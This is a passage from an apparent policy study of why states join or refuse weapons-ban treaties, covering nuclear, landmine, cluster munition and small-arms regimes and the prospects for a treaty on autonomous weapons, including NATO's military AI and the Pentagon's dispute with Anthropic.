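Whether Kazakhstan counts as an umbrella state depends on how researchers define a nuclear umbrella. Mathy counted it because it belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia. Norwegian People's Aid did not, because that alliance has never adopted a document giving it a nuclear role and Kazakhstan has promised, in Central Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, not to encourage nuclear weapons. Both choices are defensible, but if researchers take a state off the list because it rejects nuclear weapons, the claim that umbrella states never join becomes true by definition. This problem does not arise for NATO members, because they endorse nuclear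 deterrence in the alliance's joint documents.

Region and alliance are also hard to separate in Europe, where 32 of 47 states either have nuclear weapons or are protected by an ally's. Of the 15 with neither, six (40 per cent) have signed or ratified the treaty, compared with 93 of the 140 such states outside Europe (66 per cent). Alliances therefore account for most of Europe's resistance, but perhaps not all of it. Several of the other nine European states in this group, such as Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, want to join NATO, so the alliance may influence them before they are members.

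Mathy did not test regime type. Karlas found that democracies ratify other weapons treaties faster, but most rich democracies are under the US umbrella, which would hide any similar tendency with the nuclear ban. The parties to the ban include democracies such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand and one-party states such as Cuba, Laos and Viet Nam. Its opponents include both Denmark and North Korea. No state under the US umbrella has joined the ban, so any effect of democracy has not been strong enough to change that.

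### Why the allies stayed out

Joint operations cannot be the whole explanation. Many lawyers and campaigners think a NATO member could join the nuclear weapons ban and remain in the alliance. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, said this in *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016), before the negotiations began. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, in *Nuclear Umbrella Arrangements and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2018), concluded that a member would have to give up the nuclear umbrella but could stay in its alliance and take part in joint operations that don't involve nuclear weapons. Norwegian People's Aid suggests a government could add a footnote to NATO documents stating that it does not support the use or possession of nuclear weapons on its behalf.

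No ally has tried this. The allies least involved in nuclear operations have stayed out as firmly as the rest. According to Norwegian People's Aid, 15 umbrella states provide aircraft or other capabilities that support a nuclear mission, while the other 18, including Iceland, Luxembourg and Albania, provide none.

The political consequences probably matter more. Dall (2017) argued that NATO membership would be incompatible with the ban for as long as nuclear weapons remained central to the alliance's defence. Chatham House was more open to the legal arguments but expected severe retaliation from other allies against a member that joined, including on matters unrelated to nuclear weapons. New Zealand faced such retaliation in 1986, when the United States suspended its defence commitment after New Zealand refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons. Smaller departures have had milder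 consequences. Norway has long kept nuclear-armed ships out of its waters in peacetime without losing the protection of the nuclear umbrella. SIPRI (2023) found that umbrella states usually side with their protector but have sometimes taken a different position.

A state can depend on the United States for its defence and still join the nuclear ban treaty. The Philippines and Thailand, both US treaty allies, have joined, as has Palau, a Pacific island state whose defence is entirely an American responsibility. Micronesia has the same arrangement as Palau but votes against the treaty. Norwegian People's Aid does not count the Philippines or Thailand as nuclear umbrella states, and this seems to matter more than having an alliance.

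Doubts about American protection do not appear to have softened the allies' opposition to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, as they might have if fear of displeasing Washington were the main motive. Norwegian People's Aid describes changing relations between the United States and its traditional partners, and growing debate in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea about acquiring nuclear weapons. Some umbrella states observed the first two meetings of the treaty's members, but none of the 31 that oppose it attended the third, in March 2025. Some governments therefore appear to value nuclear deterrence itself and would look for a substitute if American protection ended. The treaty's members, by contrast, ended their Review Conference on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against the "fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*,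 2026).

### Joining the mine ban without Washington

The mine ban is the strongest evidence against the idea that allies simply follow their protector. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes. The other governments, many of them NATO allies, refused, and the United States did not sign. By the end of 2012, every other NATO member had joined the treaty, as had Australia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines and Thailand.

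These governments may have expected little punishment. President Bill Clinton soon said that the United States would join the mine ban treaty by 2006 if it found suitable alternatives to mines, so Washington could hardly treat its allies' membership as a betrayal. Their defence also did not depend on American mines, so they could destroy their own stocks and still count on US aircraft, ships and troops.

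Unlike the other close allies, South Korea never joined the treaty. Mines along its border with North Korea have long been part of its joint defence plans with the United States. The security view also predicts that South Korea would stay out, since few states have a more threatening neighbour. But South Korea is also the only place where Washington said it needed mines to protect an ally.

Some of the allies that did join the mine ban worried about joint operations with non-members, because the treaty forbids members to assist in prohibited acts and has no clause on such operations. When Canada ratified the treaty, it therefore declared that merely taking part in an operation with forces that use mines would not count as assistance. Australia and the United Kingdom made similar declarations.

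### Article 21 of the cluster munition ban

Eleven years later, the same worry nearly divided the governments negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and other US allies feared that their soldiers could be prosecuted if American forces used cluster munitions during a joint operation. They wanted the treaty to protect their soldiers, and the United States, which did not attend, lobbied them to insist on it.

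US allies obtained an exception for joint operations in Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The article's third paragraph allows members to engage in military cooperation and operations with non-members that might do things the treaty prohibits. Under the fourth paragraph, a member still may not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use where it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions. A Canadian pilot may thus fly in a coalition whose American members drop cluster bombs, but a Canadian commander who alone decides which munitions to use may not ask for them.

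In exchange, supporters of a strict ban won two duties in the same article. Members must encourage other states to join and make their best efforts to discourage non-members from using cluster munitions. The wider bargain in Dublin also left out the transition period some allies had wanted, and the United Kingdom gave up two types of munition it had hoped to keep.

Campaigners objected that Article 21 weakens the ban on assistance, and some members have interpreted it broadly. Australian law, for example, lets visiting forces from non-member states store cluster munitions in the country. Yet the clause achieved what the allies wanted, and 23 of NATO's 32 members now belong to the treaty. Besides the United States, those outside are Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Türkiye. Most of them are close to Russia, and Greece and Türkiye are wary of each other, so the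 security view explains their absence better than loyalty to Washington does.

Allies joined the cluster munition ban once its text had dealt with joint operations, which is good evidence that joint operations had been a real obstacle. The nuclear ban also leaves room for joint operations with conventional weapons, at least as the Harvard clinic reads it, but no state under a nuclear umbrella has joined. The difference is that the nuclear ban would require these states to renounce part of the protection their ally provides.

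### When an alliance brings states in

Alliances can also bring states into a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring any. Karlas cites four studies, published between 2003 and 2015, which found that an alliance with the United States or the Soviet Union made a state more likely to join the treaty.

Both superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had the means to press their allies to join. South Korea ratified it in 1975, while the United States was pressing it to give up a nuclear weapons programme. Allies protected by a superpower's nuclear weapons also had less need for their own, and they could join the treaty without giving up that protection. NATO members could even host American nuclear weapons, because the United States kept custody of them. Karlas doubts that alliances could play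 the same role in treaties on mines and similar weapons. No superpower campaigned for the mine ban, and an ally's promise of protection is a less direct substitute for mines than for nuclear weapons.

| Treaty | US position | NATO members inside, of 32 | Effect on US protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Member | 32 | Leaves the umbrella in place |
| Mine ban | Outside | 26 | Slight, except in Korea |
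| Cluster munition ban | Outside | 23 | Slight, since Article 21 permits joint operations |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Opposed | 0 | Members must renounce the umbrella |

These cases suggest that an alliance keeps states out of a treaty when the weapon is central to the protection they receive, but otherwise has little effect unless the protector campaigns for the treaty. This would explain Norway's different choices on mines and nuclear weapons.

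The condition that a weapon be central to the protector's defense of its allies rests on very few cases. Only nuclear weapons, and arguably mines in Korea, have been both central to American protection and banned by a treaty. The protector also presses allies hardest over the weapons that matter most to it, so it is hard to tell whether they refuse a ban because of the weapon's role or because of the pressure. An analyst also has to judge how central a weapon is from military plans and budgets, because inferring it from an ally's refusal to join the treaty would make the argument circular.

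### Military AI in allied plans

NATO is adopting AI faster in its headquarters than in its weapons. In April 2025 it announced that it had bought a version of Maven, the American targeting software, after a purchasing process of about six months. The software is for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Commanders from many allied countries can now plan from the same AI-assisted picture of a battlefield.

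Plans for NATO's eastern border go further. General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the US Army in Europe and Africa, announced an Eastern Flank Deterrence Line in July 2025. It is meant to connect allied sensors, missile launchers and uncrewed vehicles through shared data, beginning in the Baltic states. In January 2026 Thomas Lowin, a German general at NATO's land command, told the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* about a planned zone along the borders with Russia and Belarus in which an attacker would first meet sensors and automated systems. He said humans would remain responsible for any decision to use weapons.

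Allies outside NATO are making similar preparations. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet, shot down a target drone with an American-made missile while working with crewed aircraft. The crew of one of those aircraft authorised the shot.

Allied commanders describe their systems as mostly decision-support tools or weapons that need human approval, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover them. Autonomous weapons currently resemble cluster munitions more than nuclear weapons, because they are useful to the alliance but its promise of protection does not depend on them. If this is right, most allies could join a treaty without the United States, provided that the treaty protected joint operations. Most allies also did not follow the United States when it turned against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, although a vote is a weak test.

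The alliance's daily work depends more on targeting software than on autonomous weapons. A state that gave up Maven could still belong to NATO, but its officers would have trouble working in a headquarters that relied on it. Allies would probably resist a treaty that restricted such software more than they would resist one on autonomous weapons alone. Autonomous weapons could become as important, particularly if NATO came to need them to hold its eastern border with fewer soldiers. Allies might therefore find a treaty easier to accept now than after they have built their defence plans around these weapons.

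Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions would also be hard to copy. It bars members from requesting cluster munitions only where they have exclusive control over the choice of munitions. Suppose a Polish radar detects a vehicle, software shared by the alliance ranks it as a target, and an American drone attacks it without further human action. No single country had exclusive control, so a copied clause would restrain Poland very little. Without any such clause, Poland might be assisting a prohibited attack every time it shared its radar data. To attract US allies, a treaty would have to specify which kinds of data sharing count as assistance.

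## The producer view: states that make or use a weapon resist limits on it

The producer view is about countries that have a weapon or soon will, rather than allies that may depend on one made elsewhere. These countries would lose the most from a ban. To renounce cluster munitions, Russia would have to destroy its stocks, close production lines and plan its artillery fire differently, whereas Costa Rica, which has no army, gave up nothing when it renounced them.

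### Four interests behind the word "producer"

A state may make a weapon, own it, have used it or expect to need it. These are separate interests, though a single state may have all four, and a treaty can make some of them much easier to give up than others.

An army that has used a weapon has trained with it and knows what it can do, which can make a state reluctant to give it up. But past use can also push a state towards a ban, because it leaves victims and embarrasses governments. British forces fired cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, and the United Kingdom signed the ban on them in 2008.

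A state pays only once to destroy a stockpile, and it can spread the work out. Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have eight years to do it, according to ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Losing a domestic industry is a bigger loss, since the industry brings jobs and export income every year, and its managers can lobby against limits. Negotiators can reduce that loss by exempting newer products.

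Expected future advantage is the hardest interest to measure. A government may neither make nor stockpile a weapon and still believe that it will decide its next war. A long phase-out doesn't address such a government's objection, because the government wants to be able to acquire the weapon later.

### State-owned exporters and the small arms trade

The best evidence on industry comes from Efrat's *Toward Internationally Regulated Goods* (2010). Efrat interviewed officials from 118 countries, nearly all of them in New York during or just after a 2006 UN conference on small arms. He asked whether international rules should cover the legal as well as the illicit trade in rifles, machine guns and similar weapons, whether the rules should be legally binding, and whether they needed a stronger compliance mechanism. He combined the answers into a score for each government, from 0 (favors weak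 rules) to 5 (favors strong rules). China scored 0 and Japan scored 5.

Governments that owned an arms exporter wanted weaker rules. With the other factors at their averages, having a state-owned exporter lowered the probability of a top score by 29 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 45). Having a private exporter made no significant difference. Risse summarises the finding as arms production reducing support, which omits the difference between state-owned and private exporters. Efrat suggests this is because a government earns revenue from a company it owns, can reward supporters with jobs there, and hears often from its managers. In Austria the arms industry voiced concerns about international rules, but the government still scored 5.

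The probability of a top score also rose from 11 per cent for the most autocratic states to 63 per cent for the most democratic. Giving humanitarian aid at Norway's level instead of none added 41 percentage points. A country as poor as Mali was 45 points more likely to have a top score than one as rich as Switzerland. Efrat argues that poor states can't stop guns at their own borders and want exporting countries to control them at the source. These figures don't show that industry matters less, because they compare extremes, whereas a state either owns an exporter or doesn't.

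The estimate for state-owned exporters is somewhat fragile. When Efrat measured the harm from guns by homicides instead of refugees, which cut the sample to 94 countries, the coefficient shrank by a third and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. He also did not control for threats from other states. China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel and Pakistan all had state-owned exporters, and most also had dangerous rivals. The security view may therefore explain some of the apparent producer effect.

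The United States scored only 1, and Efrat attributes this mostly to the National Rifle Association, which represents gun owners. American manufacturers also had something to lose, but in his account they had less influence than gun owners.

### Governments that had already laid mines

In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues studied past mine use in about 20 countries with current or recent civil wars where Geneva Call, a non-governmental organisation, was working. Rebels can't join the mine ban, so Geneva Call asks them to sign a similar pledge. Each observation is one government and one rebel group in one year between 2000 and 2009.

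Governments that had used mines or improvised explosive devices after 1997 were less likely to join the mine ban, with about a third the odds of other governments in a given year. That estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10 per cent level. The link was much clearer in a second model, which estimated the decisions of governments and rebels together. The number of countries already in the treaty had no detectable effect in the simpler model, but in the joint model more members made a government more likely to join.

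The rebels' behaviour also mattered. If rebels give up mines, the government loses less by doing the same and looks worse if it refuses. In Sudan, the main southern rebel movement signed the pledge in October 2001, and the government joined the treaty two years later. Across the sample, governments joined in about 9 per cent of cases where a rebel group had already signed and in about 3 per cent of the others, though this comparison rests on only eight decisions to join.

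Governments that joined the treaty used mines less than those that didn't. Gleditsch and colleagues conclude that the treaty had no notable effect, because the governments that joined were mostly those that weren't using mines anyway. That conclusion is slightly stronger than their figures support. After they allowed for who chose to join, the estimated effect shrank only from −0.65 to −0.55, while its standard error nearly doubled. The treaty may have restrained some governments, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell.

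### Producers that joined and non-producers that stayed out

Cluster munitions seem to fit the producer view. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) lists 18 states that make these weapons or reserve the right to, and none belongs to the treaty banning them. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed production by any member state after joining.

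However, the pattern is partly true by definition, because a producer that joins has to stop producing, and the monitors then count it as a former producer. A fairer test includes every state that has ever made the weapon. UN News (2025) reported that 18 countries had stopped production and that all of them except Argentina had joined. Adding the 18 current producers makes 36 states, of which 17 (47 per cent) are members, compared with 95 (59 per cent) of the roughly 161 other states.

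States that have made cluster munitions are only slightly less likely than other states to join the ban. Of the 85 or so states outside the treaty, about 66 are not known to have made the weapon.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had made both landmines and cluster munitions, but joined both bans. The producers that refused include India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, Greece and Türkiye, and Israel and Iran. Each faces a rival it takes seriously, and in most cases that rival has also stayed out. Threat seems to explain refusal among producers better than production explains refusal among states in general.

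A state may stay out of a weapons ban even when it has no industry to protect. In 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them, but it still did not join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Staying out left it free to resume production, and it has since done so, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) dates the change to September 2025, when Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

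Most of the states that refused the mine ban weren't producers either. Late in 2025, before the recent withdrawals took effect, Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) listed 12 producers among the 31 states outside the treaty. The other 19 include Morocco, which still fits the producer view as a user because it relies on minefields along its barrier in Western Sahara, and Micronesia, which doesn't fit the view at all because it has no armed forces.

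Production can also result from staying out of a treaty or leaving it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines now that they have left the treaty. A researcher comparing producers with members a few years from now would find three more producers outside the ban and might wrongly conclude that their industries had kept them out.

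### What made giving the weapon up cheap

Neither weapon was worth much to most of the producers that joined. Anti-personnel mines could cost as little as a few dollars each, so few companies depended on selling them. The mine ban also let armies keep substitutes, including anti-vehicle mines and devices that a soldier sets off by hand after seeing the target.

Cluster munitions were harder to give up. Mines Action Canada reports that 42 treaty members had destroyed 1.49 million of them by 2026, and Germany and the United Kingdom had held roughly half of these. But many were old, and the treaty still allows some of the most modern alternatives. Its definition of a cluster munition excludes any weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy or disable itself if it fails. Germany's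 SMArt 155 artillery shell meets these conditions, as does BONUS, which France and Sweden developed together. Each shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they fall and fire at a vehicle if they detect one.

Negotiators exempted such shells from the cluster munition ban because they scatter fewer duds, and this made the ban easier for Germany and France to accept. But the shells' submunitions search for a vehicle and attack it without further human action, which comes close to the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore cover a product that the exemption let both countries keep, and they would probably ask for another exemption.

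Blinding lasers are a closer precedent, because states banned them before any army relied on them. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale and the US Army was close to producing another. Both countries later joined the ban. They gave up little by joining, probably because armies already had better ways to stop an enemy soldier and could still use lasers for range-finding and guidance.

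Few armies would say the same about autonomous weapons today. Most of the governments that gave up mines in 1997 thought the weapon's military value was falling. Many governments expect the value of autonomous weapons to rise, so even those without an industry that makes them may hesitate to accept limits.

### Who makes autonomous weapons in 2026

A list of producers depends heavily on where one draws the line. The United States, Russia and China all have large programmes, but smaller military powers also make weapons that are autonomous or nearly so:

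| State | Example | Who or what chooses the target | Known buyers or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Harpy | The aircraft, when it detects a radar | China, India, South Korea and Türkiye, besides Israel |
| Türkiye | Kargu-2 armed quadcopter | An operator, according to its maker, though UN investigators described an autonomous mode | Türkiye and forces in Libya |
| South Korea | Super aEgis II sentry gun | The gun finds people and an operator approves the shot | United Arab Emirates and Qatar |
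| Iran | Shahed-136 attack drone | Planners set the coordinates before launch | Russia, which now builds its own version |
| Ukraine | Small attack drones with guidance software | Usually a pilot, after which software steers the final approach | Ukraine |

Only the Harpy clearly selects its own targets. Whether Turkey's Kargu-2 does is disputed. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya wrote that fighters there had faced the Kargu-2, and that its programming let it attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't show that the Kargu-2 had ever killed anyone in that mode.

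A wider definition produces a much longer list. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, counts the drones used in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and Africa's civil wars as autonomous weapons. This stretches the term, since a person steers the aircraft or chooses the coordinates in most drone attacks. But drones have become important enough to give many armies an interest in more autonomous ones. Deen cites US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine, and a New York Times report that they had made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front.

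That next step is getting cheap. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each. A pilot picks a target, and the kit keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the radio link. Software that also picked the target could run on similar hardware, and outsiders would find that change much harder to verify than a stockpile of mines. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had already attacked on a small scale without a human operator. Ukrainian officials have also reported finding commercial AI chips in some Russian drones.

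An army can also use such weapons without a domestic industry. Sudan's army has flown Turkish and Iranian drones in the country's civil war, and Deen reports that drone strikes in the war have killed many civilians. Any statistical test of the producer view on autonomous weapons, such as political scientist Ondřej Rosendorf's, depends on which of these states the author counts as producers.

A treaty could still succeed as cheap drones spread. More than 50 countries once made landmines, and most of them joined the ban. As more states become able to make autonomous weapons, a state's position will be harder to predict from whether it produces them and easier to predict from what its army expects of them.

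Producers may not want to keep the feature a treaty would ban. The South Korean company that makes the Super aEgis II told the BBC in 2015 that the first version could fire by itself, but that all its customers had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake. The company would have lost very little from a rule requiring human approval to fire. Ukraine has more at stake, because jamming can cut a drone's link to its human pilot at the moment of attack.

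### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Accounts of the producer view usually describe companies lobbying their government against limits. Risse, for example, cites research that describes the arms industry pushing for less restrictive rules. In the United States in 2026, however, one supplier wanted limits and the government refused them.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions the Pentagon's public dispute with the AI company Anthropic as a sign of how important military AI has become. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case,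 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

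The dispute is consistent with Efrat's finding that private companies' interests had little effect on governments' positions. Washington wanted to keep options that a supplier was asking it to give up. Of the four interests, expected future advantage fits this best.

But the government may have objected mainly to a contractor deciding how the military could use a product it had bought. Officials who reject a company's conditions could still accept the same rule in a treaty they had negotiated themselves. The Trump administration, which opposed treaty negotiations in Geneva, has shown little sign of wanting such a treaty. A later administration might accept limits in a treaty that it would reject from a company, since a treaty would also bind the other states that joined it, while Anthropic's conditions would have restrained only the United States.

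## The advocacy view: campaigns, democracy and regional example bring states in

About 160 states have given up landmines, which most armies still regarded as an ordinary weapon in 1990. Threats, alliances and arms industries give states reasons to refuse limits on weapons, but they don't explain why these states accepted one. On the advocacy view, campaigners persuaded or embarrassed governments to do so, and succeeded most often in democracies and in regions where other states had already joined the ban.

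### Price's account of the landmine campaign

The political scientist Richard Price gave the best-known version of this view in 1998, the year after governments signed the mine ban. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, draw heavily on his account in retelling the campaign against mines. When the campaign began, mines were, in Price's phrase, weapons "of no particular ill repute". The laws of war allowed them, and military planners thought them indispensable.

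Campaigners against landmines first had to convince governments that there was a problem. Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, which had staff in mined countries, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published reports on the injuries. Their figures from field hospitals showed for the first time how many people mines were maiming, and in how many countries. Human Rights Watch helped found the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and more than a thousand organisations eventually joined it.

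Price calls the next step grafting, or attaching a new rule to one that people already accept. The laws of war already required soldiers to tell civilians from combatants, and a buried mine cannot do that. Campaigners also likened mines to weapons of mass destruction, which kill indiscriminately and can escape their users' control. The comparison helped them argue for a complete ban instead of rules on careful use. They also cited studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Their account was selective in places. Rosert and Sauer note that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary.

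Staying out then became embarrassing. When the CCW negotiations on mines began in 1995, the campaign published lists to shame governments that opposed a ban and praise those that supported one. Belgium had passed a national ban and the United States had stopped exporting mines, so other governments found it harder to call the demand unrealistic. By 1997 governments that wanted to keep their mines had to justify themselves, a burden that had fallen on the critics a few years earlier.

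The political scientist Margarita Petrova sees the same change in the later campaign against cluster munitions. She argues that non-governmental organisations moved questions about the use of force from military commanders and arms control diplomats into public debate.

This account can't easily separate the campaign's effect from that of its timing. *Changing history*, a study of contemporary arms control, notes that some people acknowledged the human costs of mines and cluster munitions in the 1970s but could not overcome opposition within and between states. The campaigners of the 1990s were better organised, but they were also working after the Cold War, when few European armies expected to need minefields for defence. Either change might have been enough to persuade some governments, and a history of one successful campaign can't show which mattered more.

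### The Ottawa process

In May 1996, the CCW's review conference set different rules for "smart" mines, which disable themselves, and "dumb" ones, but banned neither kind. Canada invited governments that wanted stricter limits to a meeting in Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most delegates by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist.

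Axworthy's deadline gave each later meeting a purpose and left opponents little time to weaken the text. It also put Canada's reputation at stake, because an empty signing ceremony would have been a public failure.

A core group of governments, including Austria, Belgium, Norway and South Africa, shared the work with Canada. Austria drafted the text as a complete ban, so anyone who wanted an exception had to argue for it. Other members hosted conferences or lobbied their allies. Campaigners provided expertise and publicity and attended the meetings as observers, whereas at the CCW they could sit in the main sessions only as members of a government's delegation.

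The governments met outside the CCW, in Vienna, Bonn, Brussels and finally Oslo. Only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, and the rest could attend as observers. This kept out governments that might have come to block an agreement. Regional conferences held alongside the main ones gave smaller foreign ministries a chance to learn about the subject and hear their neighbours' positions.

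If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide. This rule changed the bargaining even without a vote, because delegations with unpopular demands knew they would be outvoted. The United States took part in Oslo and tried to weaken the treaty, while China, India and Russia stayed away. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed.

### The Oslo process

Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions. At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, only 25 states supported a Swedish declaration calling for an agreement on these weapons. Rosert and Sauer report that some feared too few governments would accept Norway's invitation to negotiate outside the CCW. But 49 governments came to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008.

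Governments promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Those that disagreed about which weapons this covered could all sign and leave the definition for later. This brought in doubtful states such as the United Kingdom and Germany, but it also let them bargain over the definition, which is how the treaty came to exempt the most modern shells.

Conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington followed. A state had to endorse a declaration drawn up in Wellington before it could negotiate at the final conference in Dublin. This requirement was a milder version of Ottawa's entry rule. *Ending Civilian Suffering*, a study of humanitarian disarmament law, reports that the Dublin conference adopted the convention on 30 May 2008 and that it entered into force on 1 August 2010. Here too, the rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

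Both processes produced strong treaties quickly, largely because governments that disagreed with the aim had little influence. The entry rules also brought in mainly states that already wanted a ban, so attendance is poor evidence that the conferences persuaded anyone.

### The same campaign reached every state

Karlas's objection to the advocacy view is that every state faced the same campaign. The campaign therefore can't explain why France ratified in 1998 while Finland waited until 2012, though it may explain why governments banned mines in the 1990s and not in the 1970s.

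One reply is that the same campaign has more effect in an open society. Where newspapers can print photographs of mine victims and members of parliament can question ministers about them, ignoring the subject hurts a government politically. Researchers have tested this only indirectly, using democracy as a stand-in for openness. Karlas found that democracies ratify sooner, and Efrat found that they favoured stronger rules on small arms.

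However, a democracy score also reflects elections, courts and perhaps a general habit of joining treaties. Karlas mentions such a habit as a possible influence on who joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His wider study of arms control treaties found the same link with democracy, and it covers the period from 1963, long before the landmine campaign. Campaigns are therefore unlikely to be the only reason democracies join.

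Regional example has been easier to measure, as the share of a region's states that have already ratified. Karlas found that a high share makes ratification more likely, and Mathy found much the same for early signatures of the nuclear weapons ban. A government may copy its neighbours, or may not want to be the last one left outside. But neighbours also share threats, aid donors and allies. If every state in a peaceful region joins because it faces few threats, the figures will look as though the states had followed one another. A state can also destroy its mines more safely once a neighbour has done so, which is an effect of security rather than example.

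National campaigns also differed in strength, but none of the ratification studies discussed here measures this. A researcher could count campaign groups, newspaper articles or parliamentary questions in each country before it ratified. The results would need careful interpretation, because activists tend to organise where they expect to be heard. The United States fits this explanation poorly. Physicians for Human Rights, Human Rights Watch and Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign, were all American, but the United States did not join the landmine treaty. Small Pacific and Caribbean states joined early without large domestic movements.

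The statistical evidence for the advocacy view concerns democracy and region. The evidence that campaigns matter comes from histories like Price's, which are better at showing how a treaty came about than which states would join it.

### An unsuitable template

Rosert and Sauer asked whether the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, could repeat these successes. They compared it in detail with the campaigns on blinding lasers and landmines, and more briefly with the one on cluster munitions.

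| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury people could picture | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | Similar to mines | None peculiar to the weapon |
| Main legal argument | Unnecessary suffering | Harm to civilians | Harm to civilians | Harm to civilians |
| Leading states | Sweden and France | Canada | Norway | None |
| Result | CCW protocol, 1995 | Separate treaty, 1997 | Separate treaty, 2008 | No treaty |

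Diplomats in the 1970s treated blinding lasers as one of several future weapons, which seemed less urgent than napalm. The ICRC took up the subject in 1989 and made progress by focusing on blindness, which everyone can imagine and most people dread. It relied more on expertise than publicity, and had held four expert meetings by 1991. The United States moved from opposing a ban to leading support for one, and in exchange got a narrow text that covered only weapons designed to blind permanently.

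Autonomous weapons lack such a recognisable effect. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and a drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like one that a pilot controls. It causes the same wounds as any other missile or bomb. The phrase "killer robots" won attention but sounded like science fiction, which opponents used to dismiss the talks as premature.

Rosert and Sauer also doubted the campaign's main legal argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The argument had worked against mines because a mine will never be able to make that distinction. Better software might one day make it as well as a soldier does, and the argument would then fail. These weapons do violate the principle of human control over the use of force, but that principle was not yet an established rule of law.

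They also did not think the campaign was ready to leave the CCW. Scholars who study how norms spread estimate that about a third of all states, including influential ones, must support a new norm before others follow quickly. In 2020 only 30 members of the CCW supported a ban. Norway and Canada, which had led earlier processes, were fairly quiet.

They advised campaigners to argue from human dignity and to demand a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They also suggested pressing for majority votes inside the CCW, since the convention does not require consensus. The last proposal looks the hardest, because the states that benefit from the veto would have strong reasons to resist it.

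Their comparison cannot show which parts of a strategy matter most, a limitation they partly acknowledge, because both of the earlier campaigns they studied closely had succeeded. Studying a campaign that used the same methods and failed would have better shown which methods made the difference.

### What the campaign has changed

The campaign has moved towards much of this advice, a shift that began before Rosert and Sauer published it. Now called Stop Killer Robots, the campaign says it wants a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons and ensure meaningful human control over force. This two-tier approach would ban some weapons and set conditions for using the rest. The campaign also argues against "digital dehumanisation", or reducing people to data points, which is close to the argument from dignity. It has grown from 160 organisations in 2020 to more than 270.

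Support among governments has grown faster. In December 2021, 68 countries were calling for a legal instrument, according to Amnesty International. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the campaign counted 130 by November 2026, while about a dozen states were opposed. Part of the increase since 2020 comes from a change in what the campaign asks for. The 30 states counted in 2020 wanted a ban, but a government that owns air defence guns can support a treaty that would only regulate them.

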